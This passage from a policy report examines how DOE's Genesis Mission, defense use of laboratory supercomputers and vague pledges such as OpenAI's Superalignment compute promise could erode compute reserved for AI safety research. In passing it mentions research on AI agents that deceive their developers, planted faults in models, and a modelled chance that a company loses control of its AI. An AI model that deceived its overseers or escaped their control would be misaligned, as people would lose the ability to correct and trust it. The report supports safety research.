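Budgets influence who gets machine time because ALCC favors teams that DOE already funds. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, notes that the order launching Genesis committed no money, and the administration and Congress have been arguing about funding ever since.

| Amount | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | $150 million for civilian AI science and $115 million for NNSA | The 2025 budget law |
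| $320 million | First awards, December 2025 | Mostly regular DOE budgets, with some money from the 2025 law |
| $293 million | Call for projects, March 2026 | Mostly regular DOE budgets |
| Over $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 agencies, July 2026 | Those agencies' own budgets |
| $2.5 billion | Companies' contributions | Compute, models, tokens and other help |
| $1.2 billion | Request for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, fiscal 2027 | New money, which both chambers of Congress rejected |
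| About $468 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in three DOE offices, fiscal 2027 | Senate draft, November 2026 |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Critics argue that Genesis spends money that other scientists would have had. As Lockwood understands it, DOE took the $293 million from its program offices' research budgets, relabeled it as Genesis money and made the same offices compete for it. He says much the same about the $320 million, which included $79 million for SciDAC, an established program that pairs scientists with computing specialists, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion facility. Zhang found that DOE had opened some of these awards to applicants in 2024, before Genesis existed.

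Physicists told ScienceInsider in March 2026 that they expected DOE to squeeze their programs to help pay for Genesis. A few months earlier, Adrian Cho, a reporter at *Science*, had described a related fear that DOE would build its new AI and fusion offices out of pieces of the Office of Science. The 2027 request would cut the Office of Science by $1,101 million, according to that office's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and provide $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office.

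Those two similar sums show what the administration would rather fund, though they don't prove that one was meant to pay for the other. Within biology and environmental research, where AIP found the deepest proposed cut, much of the remaining work would focus on using AI and contributing to Genesis. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE research funding, has asked Congress to reject an $890 million cut to the office's research and add $420 million instead. It describes the addition as a 16 percent increase, which implies that the cut would remove about a third of the research money.

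In an interview marking the program's first year, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He argues to Congress that Genesis needs additional investment. He told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the program's impact and that it could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

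Both sides may have the facts roughly right. IFP, which wants Congress to give Genesis more money, agrees that most of the funding so far has come from DOE's regular budget or from funds that laboratories may spend on research they choose. If the fusion program spends its money on an AI model of a fusion reactor, the money stays with fusion researchers and Gil can reasonably deny that anyone diverted it, but a fusion researcher who doesn't use AI has still lost a chance at a grant. The $5 billion from other agencies raises the same question on a larger scale. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told Congress the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies in a year when total federal research funding was due to fall.

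The critics have the better evidence on one point, that Genesis has received little new money from Congress. That could change soon, because the stopgap law keeping DOE at 2026 funding levels expires on 11 December 2026. The final 2027 bill could adopt the Senate's ceiling, set a different one, or set none. The lack of new money is bad for safety research because a program funded from existing budgets also has to find its computing hours on existing machines, at least until the new ones arrive.

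### Safety in the order, the challenges and the awards

AI safety research has no formal place in Genesis. The order does not contain the word "safety", and it uses "alignment" once, to mean agreement with the administration's research priorities. Its security rules, which include vetting users and protecting classified data, help keep the wrong people out of the platform, but they would not reveal whether an AI agent inside it was behaving as intended. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) saw the order as a chance to modernize oversight of dual-use research, meaning work that could help make weapons as well as medicines. That would also be useful, but it concerns what people do with AI's results.

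None of the 26 challenges is about AI safety. The one with "safety" in its title would automate safety paperwork and work planning at nuclear facilities. The March call took its challenge topics from this list, so a team that wanted to study deception in AI agents would have had to present the work as part of another topic, such as automated laboratories.

The award lists also show little sign of a major AI safety program. DOE's biological and environmental research program chose 58 of the July projects, on energy, environment, genomics and the design of biological systems, according to the DOE Office of Science (2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) lists the seven that Brookhaven leads, which cover microelectronics, physics, computational science and the atmosphere. At least nine of the 12 large October awards are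 on subjects such as fusion, enzymes and geothermal energy. None of these roughly 70 projects, about a quarter of the total, is on AI safety. The rest may include one or two that are, and projects on other subjects may do some safety work, but a major safety program would probably have appeared among these.

Under President Biden, DOE proposed Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), an initiative that had much in common with Genesis but gave safety a clearer role. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act in 2024 to authorize FASST. The bill defined alignment as a field of research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Congress did not pass it, and IFP notes that FASST never got past planning.

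The bill's definition would not by itself have secured machine time for the field, but it would have helped alignment teams apply to ALCC. If the bill had passed, a team could have cited a statute showing that its subject was part of DOE's work. Today it must first persuade a program manager of that, while a Genesis team can cite an executive order and a numbered challenge.

Gil's measures of success don't give managers much reason to take on safety projects either. Zhang reports that Gil listed four to Congress in December 2025: AI computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how widely scientists adopt them. An unreliable model would presumably do badly on the last two, but one that gave good answers and only occasionally misled its users could do well on all four.

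### How Genesis could help safety research

The best argument that Genesis could still help safety research is that DOE is building the kind of system safety researchers want to study. The December 2025 awards included $30 million for an Argonne-led consortium that aims to build self-improving AI models for several branches of science. One of the October projects will develop a shared platform to run particle accelerators autonomously. Laboratories that hand such work to AI agents need to know how often the agents fail and whether anyone would notice. Accelerator operators therefore have a practical reason to pay for tests of this, and their agents would be more realistic subjects than a small model with a planted fault.

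Safety researchers would also benefit from shared tools, since Genesis is paying for the always-on models, agent software and schedulers that automated alignment research needs. The consortium includes OpenAI and Anthropic, and members are supposed to contribute resources such as computing power and tokens. A safety team on the platform might get much more use of the strongest models than it could afford by itself, but it wouldn't get their weights.

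New capacity helps safety research only if safety teams can use it. Solstice alone would have ten times as many GPUs as Equinox, and some of its time could in principle go to work outside the challenges. Lux is a discouraging example, because its published split includes no time for such work. A faster machine could also help capability research more than safety research, because the teams already on the platform would be the first to use it.

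DOE could change this without a new law. The order requires the secretary to review the list of challenges every year, in consultation with the White House, and to consider "emerging national needs". A challenge on the reliability and control of AI agents would fit that description. It would give safety teams a topic to apply under, a sponsor and a route onto the platform. But it would not guarantee them any computing hours, and DOE could drop it at the next annual review.

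Gil doesn't think an executive order is enough to protect Genesis. He told Axios that Congress needs to spend more on research and write Genesis into law with bipartisan support if the program is to outlast political changes. Genesis has the president's backing, billions of dollars in commitments and half of a new supercomputer, and a safety challenge that depended on the same order would start without any of these.

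## How defense work takes up laboratory machines

Defense users rarely have to compete for time through INCITE or ALCC. NNSA buys its own supercomputers and can move a machine from open use to a classified network. Other agencies, mainly the Pentagon, pay laboratories to house machines for them, and in a national emergency the military could try to claim priority over other users. Any of these could affect a safety reserve, but the clearest recent case of open researchers losing a machine is Venado at Los Alamos, which was moved to a classified network.

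### NNSA's own machines and their open companions

NNSA pays for its largest computers through its Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which exists to support the nuclear stockpile. El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Its main purpose is to help certify warheads, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) also plans to use it for fusion, nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

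Weapons scientists use El Capitan to estimate how far their predictions could be wrong. They run the same simulation many times with slightly different inputs, and they can always use more compute to get a finer or more certain answer. NNSA is therefore unlikely to have idle capacity to offer a reserve. Projects from the three weapons laboratories receive time on El Capitan in numbered campaigns, roughly half a year apart, so an outside safety group would need a partner at one of those laboratories.

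NNSA does provide some open capacity, because it often buys an unclassified machine alongside a classified one.

| Classified machine | Unclassified companion | Laboratory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Lassen | Lawrence Livermore | Both retired by October 2025 |
| El Capitan | Tuolumne | Lawrence Livermore | Both running |
| Mission | Vision | Los Alamos | Full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 |

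Tuolumne has the same design and chips as El Capitan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*, Livermore planned for it to have 10 to 15 percent of El Capitan's performance and to do open work in areas such as drug discovery and astrophysics. Having a separate machine protects open science to some extent, because NNSA sets the open share when it buys the hardware and can't shrink it just by changing a scheduling rule. But the open machine's lifetime depends on the weapons machine's. In *LC User Meeting*, Gonsiorowski (2025) told Livermore's users that Sierra and its open companion, Lassen, had retired and that they should move their data off quickly.

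Vision will be much larger relative to its partner, Mission, which will run only classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expects the two machines to have similar AI capabilities. Vision will serve projects that the laboratory chooses and funds, including some on national security. NVIDIA describes a third new machine, Veritas, for the same research program. Los Alamos staff could propose an AI safety project for these machines without a new law, and an outside group could collaborate with them. Congress still has to fund Mission and Vision.

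### Venado's year in the open

Los Alamos opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024. Its 2,560 Nvidia chips each combine a CPU with a GPU. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid.

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where it would share it with Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to the Albuquerque Journal, OpenAI said up to 15,000 laboratory scientists would have access, which is almost six for each GPU. The move was under way by May. By 28 August Venado, then ranked 19th in the world, was running OpenAI's o3 model for the three laboratories. Its new research subjects included the aging of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats, according to NNSA (2025).

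"The plan for Venado has always been to move it to the secure network," Mark Chadwick, an associate director, said in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). He added that the move had happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast. The August announcement also said this was the plan.

Both statements came after the laboratory had made the move public, and an outsider could easily have missed the plan. In January, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described Venado as a machine for breakthroughs in materials science, astrophysics and renewable energy. But there is good reason to believe the laboratory, because Livermore did much the same with El Capitan that spring. Researchers used El Capitan for an open project on tsunami warnings before it moved to classified work. The project won the Gordon Bell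 Prize, one of the top awards in supercomputing. NNSA seems to treat a period of open science as a normal way to break in a new machine.

Nobody had guaranteed open researchers a share of Venado, so the case can't show how DOE would treat a formal reserve. It does show how short open access can be without a guarantee. It also suggests that a machine is most at risk of being taken over for defense work when AI is advancing quickly, which is when safety researchers would most want to use it.

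If DOE had reserved 10 percent of Venado for safety research in 2024, the reserve would have been 256 GPUs, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 75 of the 30,000-hour tests described earlier. After Venado changed networks, DOE could have kept the reserve at 10 percent and still shut out every researcher without a clearance. To keep those researchers' access, the reserve would have needed a rule about which network it was on, as well as a percentage.

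The Venado case is a weaker guide to Frontier, Aurora or Lux, which belong to the Office of Science. Moving Frontier would displace about 50 INCITE projects in the middle of their awards. Venado was at a weapons laboratory and had no such program.

Los Alamos made the move before the new machine was funded, and researchers doing open science there are still waiting for a replacement. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install another AI machine for basic science in 2026. By October it expected Vision in 2027, and NNSA now expects to fully deploy Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028. If Vision is the replacement the laboratory had in mind, the gap will be about two years or more.

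Venado is a more encouraging example of access to the strongest models, since OpenAI agreed to install its own on a government computer. Los Alamos had also worked with the company to assess an earlier model, o1. The security of a classified network may well have made the deal easier. However, the announcements describe scientists using the models and do not mention studying their internals, which interpretability researchers would need to do.

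### Why a machine rarely comes back

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, and users normally reach them from secure rooms. Moving a machine onto one takes months. England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025, *El Capitan Systems*) told users that El Capitan would begin moving on 17 March 2025 and that all data on one of its file systems would be lost. Staff then had to check that the machine still worked, and the three laboratories had to adapt their software. Livermore scheduled full production for September, about six months after the move was due to begin.

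Moving a machine back to unclassified work is harder, because security staff would have to confirm that nothing secret remains on it. US rules treat a disk that has held classified data as classified until someone sanitizes it by an approved method or destroys it. A supercomputer can have thousands of drives, as well as chips that keep their settings when the power is off. A laboratory could avoid much of this work by buying new storage, but the machine might stand idle for months while its GPUs age.

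Designers can plan for a machine to switch between classified and open work. Sandia's Red Storm, which began running in 2005, had cabinets that could disconnect part of the machine from its classified side and join it to the open side. Its compute nodes had no disks, which made this much simpler. Newer machines often have storage in or close to every node, as Lux does, so a laboratory that wanted this option would have to ask for it before the purchase.

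The users may be a bigger obstacle than the disks to returning a machine to open use. Once scientists at three laboratories rely on it for classified work, the change would take it away from them, and they can cite national security as a reason to keep it.

### What classification would mean for safety researchers

A researcher needs a security clearance to use a classified machine. An employer or agency has to sponsor the application, and the background investigation that follows can take many months. Vincent (2026) reports in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from startups, is prototyping a contract to speed up clearances for them. The contract would not help a university group trying to use a DOE machine.

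Foreign nationals have a worse problem, since the United States gives clearances only to its own citizens, with rare exceptions for limited access. Many AI researchers at American universities are not citizens, so if a safety team's reserved compute moved to a classified machine, half the team could be ineligible to use it.

The remaining members would find it harder to publish. Before results can leave a classified system, a reviewer has to confirm that they contain nothing secret. Some work is still made public. NVIDIA describes Los Alamos's public research on URSA, a set of AI agents that plan and run scientific experiments, and says URSA runs on Venado. But outsiders could not rerun a safety test there, and a company might reasonably doubt a finding about its model that it couldn't reproduce.

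Open machines can have publication rules too. In *Using El Capitan Systems*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asks users, including those on Tuolumne, to submit results for review before publication if they used pre-release software. This condition is much lighter because it applies only to certain software, and people without clearances can still use the machine.

The review would hinder automated alignment research most. A team of agents might produce thousands of logs, scripts and trained models in a week, and each file would have to stay on the classified system until someone cleared it. The agents would also have to use whatever models the laboratory had installed, since they could not call a company's newest model over the internet. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Los Alamos announced four months later that it was running on Venado. That is quick for a classified system,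 but a group studying the newest models would often be one release behind.

### Machines that other agencies pay for

Other agencies can pay a DOE laboratory to do work for them, and sometimes they pay for a whole computer. In August 2024 the Pentagon and NNSA inaugurated a biodefense supercomputer at Livermore, funded by the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense program. Its uses include modeling biological threats and speeding up the development of medical countermeasures. The machine, called CASSIE according to DefenseScoop, has the same architecture as El Capitan. The two agencies intended to open it to other agencies, allies, universities and companies, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Introduces New Supercomputer Focused on Biodefense Capabilities*.

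The Pentagon is planning DB-FORGE, a computing environment for biotechnology and biosecurity, in partnership with Livermore. It would receive $30 million in fiscal 2026 and $150 million in 2027, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative*. The 2027 funding is part of more than $1.3 billion that the Pentagon plans to spend that year on work connected to the Genesis Mission.

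Paid work of this kind threatens a safety reserve less than moving a machine does, because the customer pays for extra hardware. Other users lose some floor space, electricity and staff attention, but they keep their computing hours. A safety funder could copy the arrangement. The first year of DB-FORGE would cost about as much as a tenth of Frontier's annual value, and CASSIE shows that a laboratory will host a machine for one named purpose when an agency pays for it. No agency has yet offered to pay for a safety machine on that scale.

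The Pentagon can also use the open laboratories' machines through Genesis. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says the participating agencies will use the platform that the Department of Energy (DOE) is building. That platform includes both open and classified systems, according to DOE's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. A military project that fits one of the Genesis challenges could therefore be in the same queue as a fusion project.

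### Priority in an emergency

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the Pentagon to make agreements that "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The Pentagon would make these agreements with cloud companies, operators of computing infrastructure and other private firms to prepare the military for a major conflict. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy.

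The plan does not name the national laboratories in this passage. DOE owns or hosts their machines, so the Pentagon would more likely ask the energy secretary or the president for time than sign a contract for it. DOE could already grant that time through ALCC, whose purposes include responding to national emergencies. But companies share the new machines, and if AMD or Oracle signed a priority agreement that covered its time on Lux, a safety group renting some of that time could be placed behind the military.

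The president also has powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the government could use them to buy GPUs and put its order ahead of other buyers'. The paper proposes this for a public cloud, but the Pentagon could use the same powers for military orders, which would delay a reserve whose chips had not yet arrived. In February 2026, the law became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

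Later Pentagon documents are more direct about the laboratories. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon. It commits the department to "support and leverage" the Genesis platform so that the military benefits fully from the country's AI compute. It also directs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board can presumably waive only the Pentagon's own rules, so it could not cancel a reserve at a DOE laboratory. The wartime approach matters more than the board, because it could lead the department to ask for priority on laboratory machines in any year.

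Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant alignment between offices rather than the alignment of AI systems. Either way, the memo gives officials little reason to reserve compute for safety research.

Pressure on the laboratories could ease if the Pentagon gets its own machines. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described a plan called AI Arsenal to Congress in May (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). National centers of at least 100 megawatts would train large models on classified data, and smaller centers would serve regional commands and units in the field. A single national center would draw more than two-fifths of the 230 megawatts that DOE reports for all its supercomputers. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the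 Pentagon has asked for $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal in fiscal 2027. That is about four times the whole request for the Office of Science. Congress still has to approve the money, and the centers will take time to build.

Stanley reported that the military's daily use of AI data rose eightfold in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. He credited the Pentagon's own targeting and data systems and did not mention any laboratory supercomputer. This is mildly reassuring for a reserve, though a longer war or one against a stronger opponent could create much more demand.

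### The argument that security comes first

The argument for putting defense first is strongest for nuclear weapons. If the simulations that replace nuclear tests gave wrong results about the warheads, or an adversary came to believe they had, it could lead to war. Congress also funded El Capitan to run these simulations. A safety group that asked for a tenth of the machine would be asking NNSA to accept more uncertainty about the stockpile in exchange for research that could run elsewhere.

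War is also a strong reason to give defense work priority, because delays can kill people. An alignment experiment that starts a month late usually loses only the month, whereas a late warning of a missile attack is useless. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. If an enemy can destroy the data centers the military rents, the military has good reason to want reserved access to well-protected machines at home.

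Supporters of a reserve can accept most of this and still object to giving defense permanent priority. Laboratories can return hours to the reserve after an emergency, but a classified machine stays classified. Defense demand also has no natural limit, since a better weapons simulation or a faster targeting system is always useful. If defense always came first, safety research would get only the leftover hours, and there might never be any.

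They can also argue that safety research is itself security work. The Action Plan says experts often can't explain why a model produced a given answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program on interpretability and control. This is a better argument for a share of defense compute than an appeal to AI risk in general, but it supports research on the reliability of military systems more than research on whether future AI systems might deceive their developers.

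### Which safety tests need a classified machine

Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon is the clearest case of safety work that needs a classified machine. Testers have to compare the model's answers with real design information, which is secret, and even the list of questions could reveal what matters in a design. Some biological tests also involve secret information, which is presumably why guardrails against biological threats are among Venado's classified subjects. A cybersecurity test needs a classified machine if it uses a copy of a military network or software flaws that the government keeps secret. Other cybersecurity tests can run on simulated networks on unclassified machines.

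These tests must be kept secret, but many need little compute. If a question takes ten seconds on one GPU, 30,000 questions take about 83 GPU-hours, less than a day on a four-GPU server. Tests in which agents spend hours on each attempt use far more compute, but even those would need only a small part of a machine like Venado.

Most other safety research needs no classified data. This includes the work that uses the most compute, such as studying the inner workings of open-weight models, planting faults in small models and running teams of alignment agents. A sensible reserve would therefore have a small classified part on an NNSA machine and a much larger open part elsewhere, each with its own number of hours. With a single total, DOE could meet its promise entirely with classified hours that most safety researchers could not use.

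## How a reserved share shrinks without being abolished

DOE could reduce the share of computing that safety work gets without canceling the reserve. It could buy machines that the reserve doesn't cover, give safety jobs low priority, or let other work count as safety. Each step might have a sensible reason. The best-known example of a promised share that fell far short without anyone withdrawing it comes from a company.

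### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to carry out its four-year pledge of compute for alignment. Less than a year later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept its pledge and that company leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though its total budget never came close to the pledged 20 percent. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team actually got about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

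Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. Still, the two investigations came two years apart and had similar findings, so the team very probably got a small fraction of the compute OpenAI had promised.

The wording of the pledge made this easier. One person said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The words "secured to date" were a bigger weakness because they tied the pledge to the chips OpenAI had in mid-2023. OpenAI could have handed over every chip it promised while safety's share of its compute fell sharply. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its stock on the day of the pledge is 1.25 percent of its stock four years later. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, that share falls below 0.1 percent.

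OpenAI's later statements changed what the pledge covered. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, and presented this as the commitment made the previous July. That version covers more chips, but "safety efforts" can include abuse filters that OpenAI needs for its products anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added a compute overhead of about 20 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The monitoring may well be worth the overhead, but it supervises existing models and is not research on how to align future ones. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

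The Superalignment team had to request its GPUs from people who also had products to launch. At a national laboratory, safety researchers would have to request compute from facility directors and DOE program managers who also had Genesis projects to support.

### The delivered share

A simple formula separates the promise from what safety research receives:

delivered share = promised share × baseline coverage × fraction of hours delivered × fraction that is really safety work

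Baseline coverage is the part of the laboratories' total capacity that the promise applies to. The fraction of hours delivered is the number of hours safety teams used divided by the number DOE promised them on the covered machines.

As an illustration, suppose DOE promises 10 percent. The baseline covers a third of its capacity, safety teams get 80 percent of their hours, and 70 percent of the work in the reserve is genuine:

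0.10 × 1/3 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.019

Safety research receives about 1.9 percent of the laboratories' compute. If the laboratories had 100,000 identical GPUs, safety research would get about 1,870 of them instead of the 10,000 that DOE seemed to promise. DOE could still truthfully report that safety teams received four-fifths of their hours.

The formula can also help show what to fix first. In this example, full baseline coverage would raise the delivered share to 5.6 percent, while delivering every hour and excluding all the doubtful projects would together raise it only to 3.3 percent.

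Reserved capacity has to be measured by how much AI work the chips can do. If DOE counted only hours, it could meet its promise with its oldest GPUs. OpenAI reportedly used old GPUs for the little compute it gave its safety team.

| Way of loss | Factor it lowers | Visible sign | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines outside the baseline | Baseline coverage | The reserve stays flat while total capacity grows | A list of all machines, with the reserve's hours on each |
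| "Up to" wording | Promised share | Awards stay below the maximum year after year | Hours awarded beside hours available |
| Cuts for unused hours | Hours delivered | Safety projects finish the year with less than their first award | Each cut, its date and the project that got the hours |
| Low scheduler priority | Hours delivered | Safety jobs wait longer than other jobs of the same size | Submission and start times of every job |
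| Emergency use without repayment | Hours delivered | The emergency ends and the hours don't return | Who ordered each diversion, its size and the repayment date |
| Hours without models, staff or storage | Hours delivered | Teams hand hours back or test only small models | Models, storage and staff assigned to each project |
| Other work under a safety label | Genuine safety work | Projects arrive from other programs with few changes | Proposals, reviewers' decisions and earlier funding |

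### Machines outside the baseline

Officials who promise to reserve computing capacity naturally list the machines they have, so later machines fall outside the promise unless someone amends it. Suppose DOE had reserved 10 percent of Frontier and Aurora in 2024. The two machines have about 103,000 GPUs, so the reserve would have been about 10,300. Lux, Equinox and Solstice would add roughly 114,000 more. If nobody amended the promise, the reserve would still be about 10,300 GPUs, but its share of the GPUs in all five machines would be less than 5 percent. Its share of total computing speed would fall further, because the new chips are much faster at AI work.

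A promise that names Frontier would also end when that machine is retired. Adding "and its successors" would extend the promise to Discovery but not to Solstice, which doesn't replace an existing machine.

DOE may have good reasons to exclude a machine from the reserve, such as when a company paid for half of it or Congress funded it for weapons work. If DOE discloses the exclusion, supporters of the reserve can ask for a larger percentage of the remaining machines. The problem arises when the promised share stays at 10 percent but the list of machines it covers is out of date.

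"Up to" wording also has a reasonable cause, since facility managers can't predict how many good proposals will arrive and don't want nodes to stand idle while they wait for better ones. But a manager can award nothing and still keep a promise of "up to 10 percent". A change like INCITE's, from a minimum to a maximum, can go unnoticed until a year when computing time is scarce.

### Hours that never arrive

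A low place in the queue can shrink a team's award as well as delay its work. Suppose a safety team plans to run its agents steadily for a year, in runs of 24 hours. If each run waits 48 hours to start, the agents work one day in three. By 1 November, four months into ALCC's year, the team has used 11 percent of its award instead of 33, and it loses part of the remainder under ALCC's rule on unused hours. The project would then look slow in the facility's usage report, even though the queue caused the delay.

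Many safety jobs are small, so the scheduling priority for large jobs would make them wait longer than average even if nobody discriminated against them. If safety jobs wait as long as other small jobs, the general scheduling rules are causing the delay, but if they wait longer, somebody has given them a lower priority.

Emergency use is harder to object to at the time. If DOE took a tenth of Frontier's hours from safety research for six weeks, the reserve would lose about 715,000 node-hours, roughly what the median INCITE project gets in a year. Afterward, other displaced users would also want their time back, and the official who ordered the diversion would have no hours of their own to replace the ones the reserve lost. Moving a machine to a classified network, as happened with Venado, is worse because the same researchers can't get the lost hours back.

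Late repayment also does harm that a count of hours doesn't show. In Gan's model, safety knowledge that a company gains early lowers the danger at every later stage, so the best schedules weight safety compute heavily toward the start. One schedule gives safety research more than a third of all compute at first and only 5 percent by the halfway point of the advance in capability. Timing also matters at a national laboratory, even though it isn't a company racing to build stronger AI. If a team tests a model a year late, people may already have been using it for a year.

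### Hours without the means to use them

Laboratories award node-hours, but storage, engineers and access to models usually depend on separate decisions. If an interpretability team records 20 layers of the 4,096-number model described earlier over 10 billion word fragments, it produces about 1,600 terabytes of data. A storage allowance of 100 terabytes would hold a sixteenth of that. The team could analyze the recordings as they appear and discard them, but it would then have to run the model again for every new question.

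Safety teams also need staff who can get their code running. Frontier and Lux use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's, but researchers write much AI software for Nvidia's first. A small safety team without an engineer who knows the machine could spend months getting its code to run while its award sat unused. The project would again appear slow to use its hours.

A team can also spend its hours on whatever runs easily. Ten thousand repetitions of a test on a small open-weight model use up an award as fully as a hard experiment does. The laboratory would report full use, and the formula, which counts hours, would record no loss. Someone therefore has to check what the teams ran as well as how much.

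### What counts as safety research

Some genuine safety work makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came largely out of alignment research and also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The problem is greater for automated alignment research, because software that lets agents design, run and interpret experiments on deception would also let them run experiments on training stronger models.

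Projects that add little to AI safety can still be labeled as safety work. A Genesis team that wanted a more reliable laboratory agent could honestly say its project belonged in the reserve, even if it only tuned the agent for one instrument and learned nothing that applied to other AI systems. Teams would be more tempted to apply for reserved hours as queues elsewhere grew longer. Reserve managers would have reason to accept a few borderline projects, because unused hours look bad.

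Gan treats these problems separately. He notes that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs one, but that this does not establish the job's purpose. He then assumes that the regulator classifies every job correctly and calculates what happens when safety work also advances capability, which he calls spillover.

In the model, one company divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the company has a 75 percent chance of losing control of its AI. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. A regulator can move compute into safety research as long as customers don't lose too much service and no advance slips by more than a year. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other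 half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth.

To represent spillover, Gan counts each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Under a rule that raises the safety share to 14.5 percent by taking compute from customers, spillover speeds up capability research by a little under 2 percent and raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. That added risk is small relative to the large increase in safety work.

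Spillover has a larger effect on what the regulator should have chosen. Because better models arrive sooner, customers lose less than expected, and a regulator who knew this could choose still more safety compute and cut the risk by a further 5.4 points. So in this model, the main harm from not knowing about spillover is too little safety research. This suggests that a laboratory's reviewers should not reject a project just because it might also make models stronger. They should worry more about projects that produce no safety knowledge, which Gan's model leaves out and the last fraction in the formula is meant to capture.

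Gan also asks what a regulator loses by fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works. He considers 13 cases, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it spills over into capability, and whether danger continues after the most capable system arrives. The regulator picks the constant split whose worst shortfall across them is smallest. In the ten cases without spillover, under the same limit on lost service, this split comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split that a fully informed regulator could pick. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Uncertainty about how productive the research will be is therefore a weak reason to put off a reserve, at least if the model is roughly right.

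A constant share is still not the best rule. In Gan's main case, the best constant share leaves a 57.7 percent chance of catastrophe, while a share that starts high and falls leaves a 51 percent chance with the same loss to customers. But a laboratory might do better with a constant share, because only someone who knew the schedule could tell a planned decline from other users taking over the reserve.

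The weakest assumption for this purpose is that the regulator can see and enforce every allocation and that the company has no aims of its own. This amounts to setting every fraction in the delivered-share formula to one. Gan's results support committing early, provided the share survives afterward.

Reviewers could judge whether a project is genuine safety research by its stated purpose, its methods or its results. A stated purpose is easy to check, but a team can easily write one that qualifies. A list of approved methods, such as interpretability or red-teaming, is harder to exploit but will go out of date, and it would admit a team that used interpretability only to make a model cheaper to run. Results are the best evidence, but they arrive after the team has used its computing time. A reasonable compromise would be to ask before the award what the team expects to learn about how AI systems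 fail, and to compare the results with that answer before renewing the award. Reviewers could also ask whether the project already had computing time from another program. If it did, moving it into the reserve adds nothing to safety research, even if the work is genuine.

### Tracing one safety share to its source

The most concrete published figure for a company's safety share depends heavily on how compute is labeled and what total it is measured against. Gan notes that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety. The number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. It covers 13 to 20 July and counts only compute for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The total therefore excludes compute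 for serving customers, and Gan adds that the labels were best-effort.

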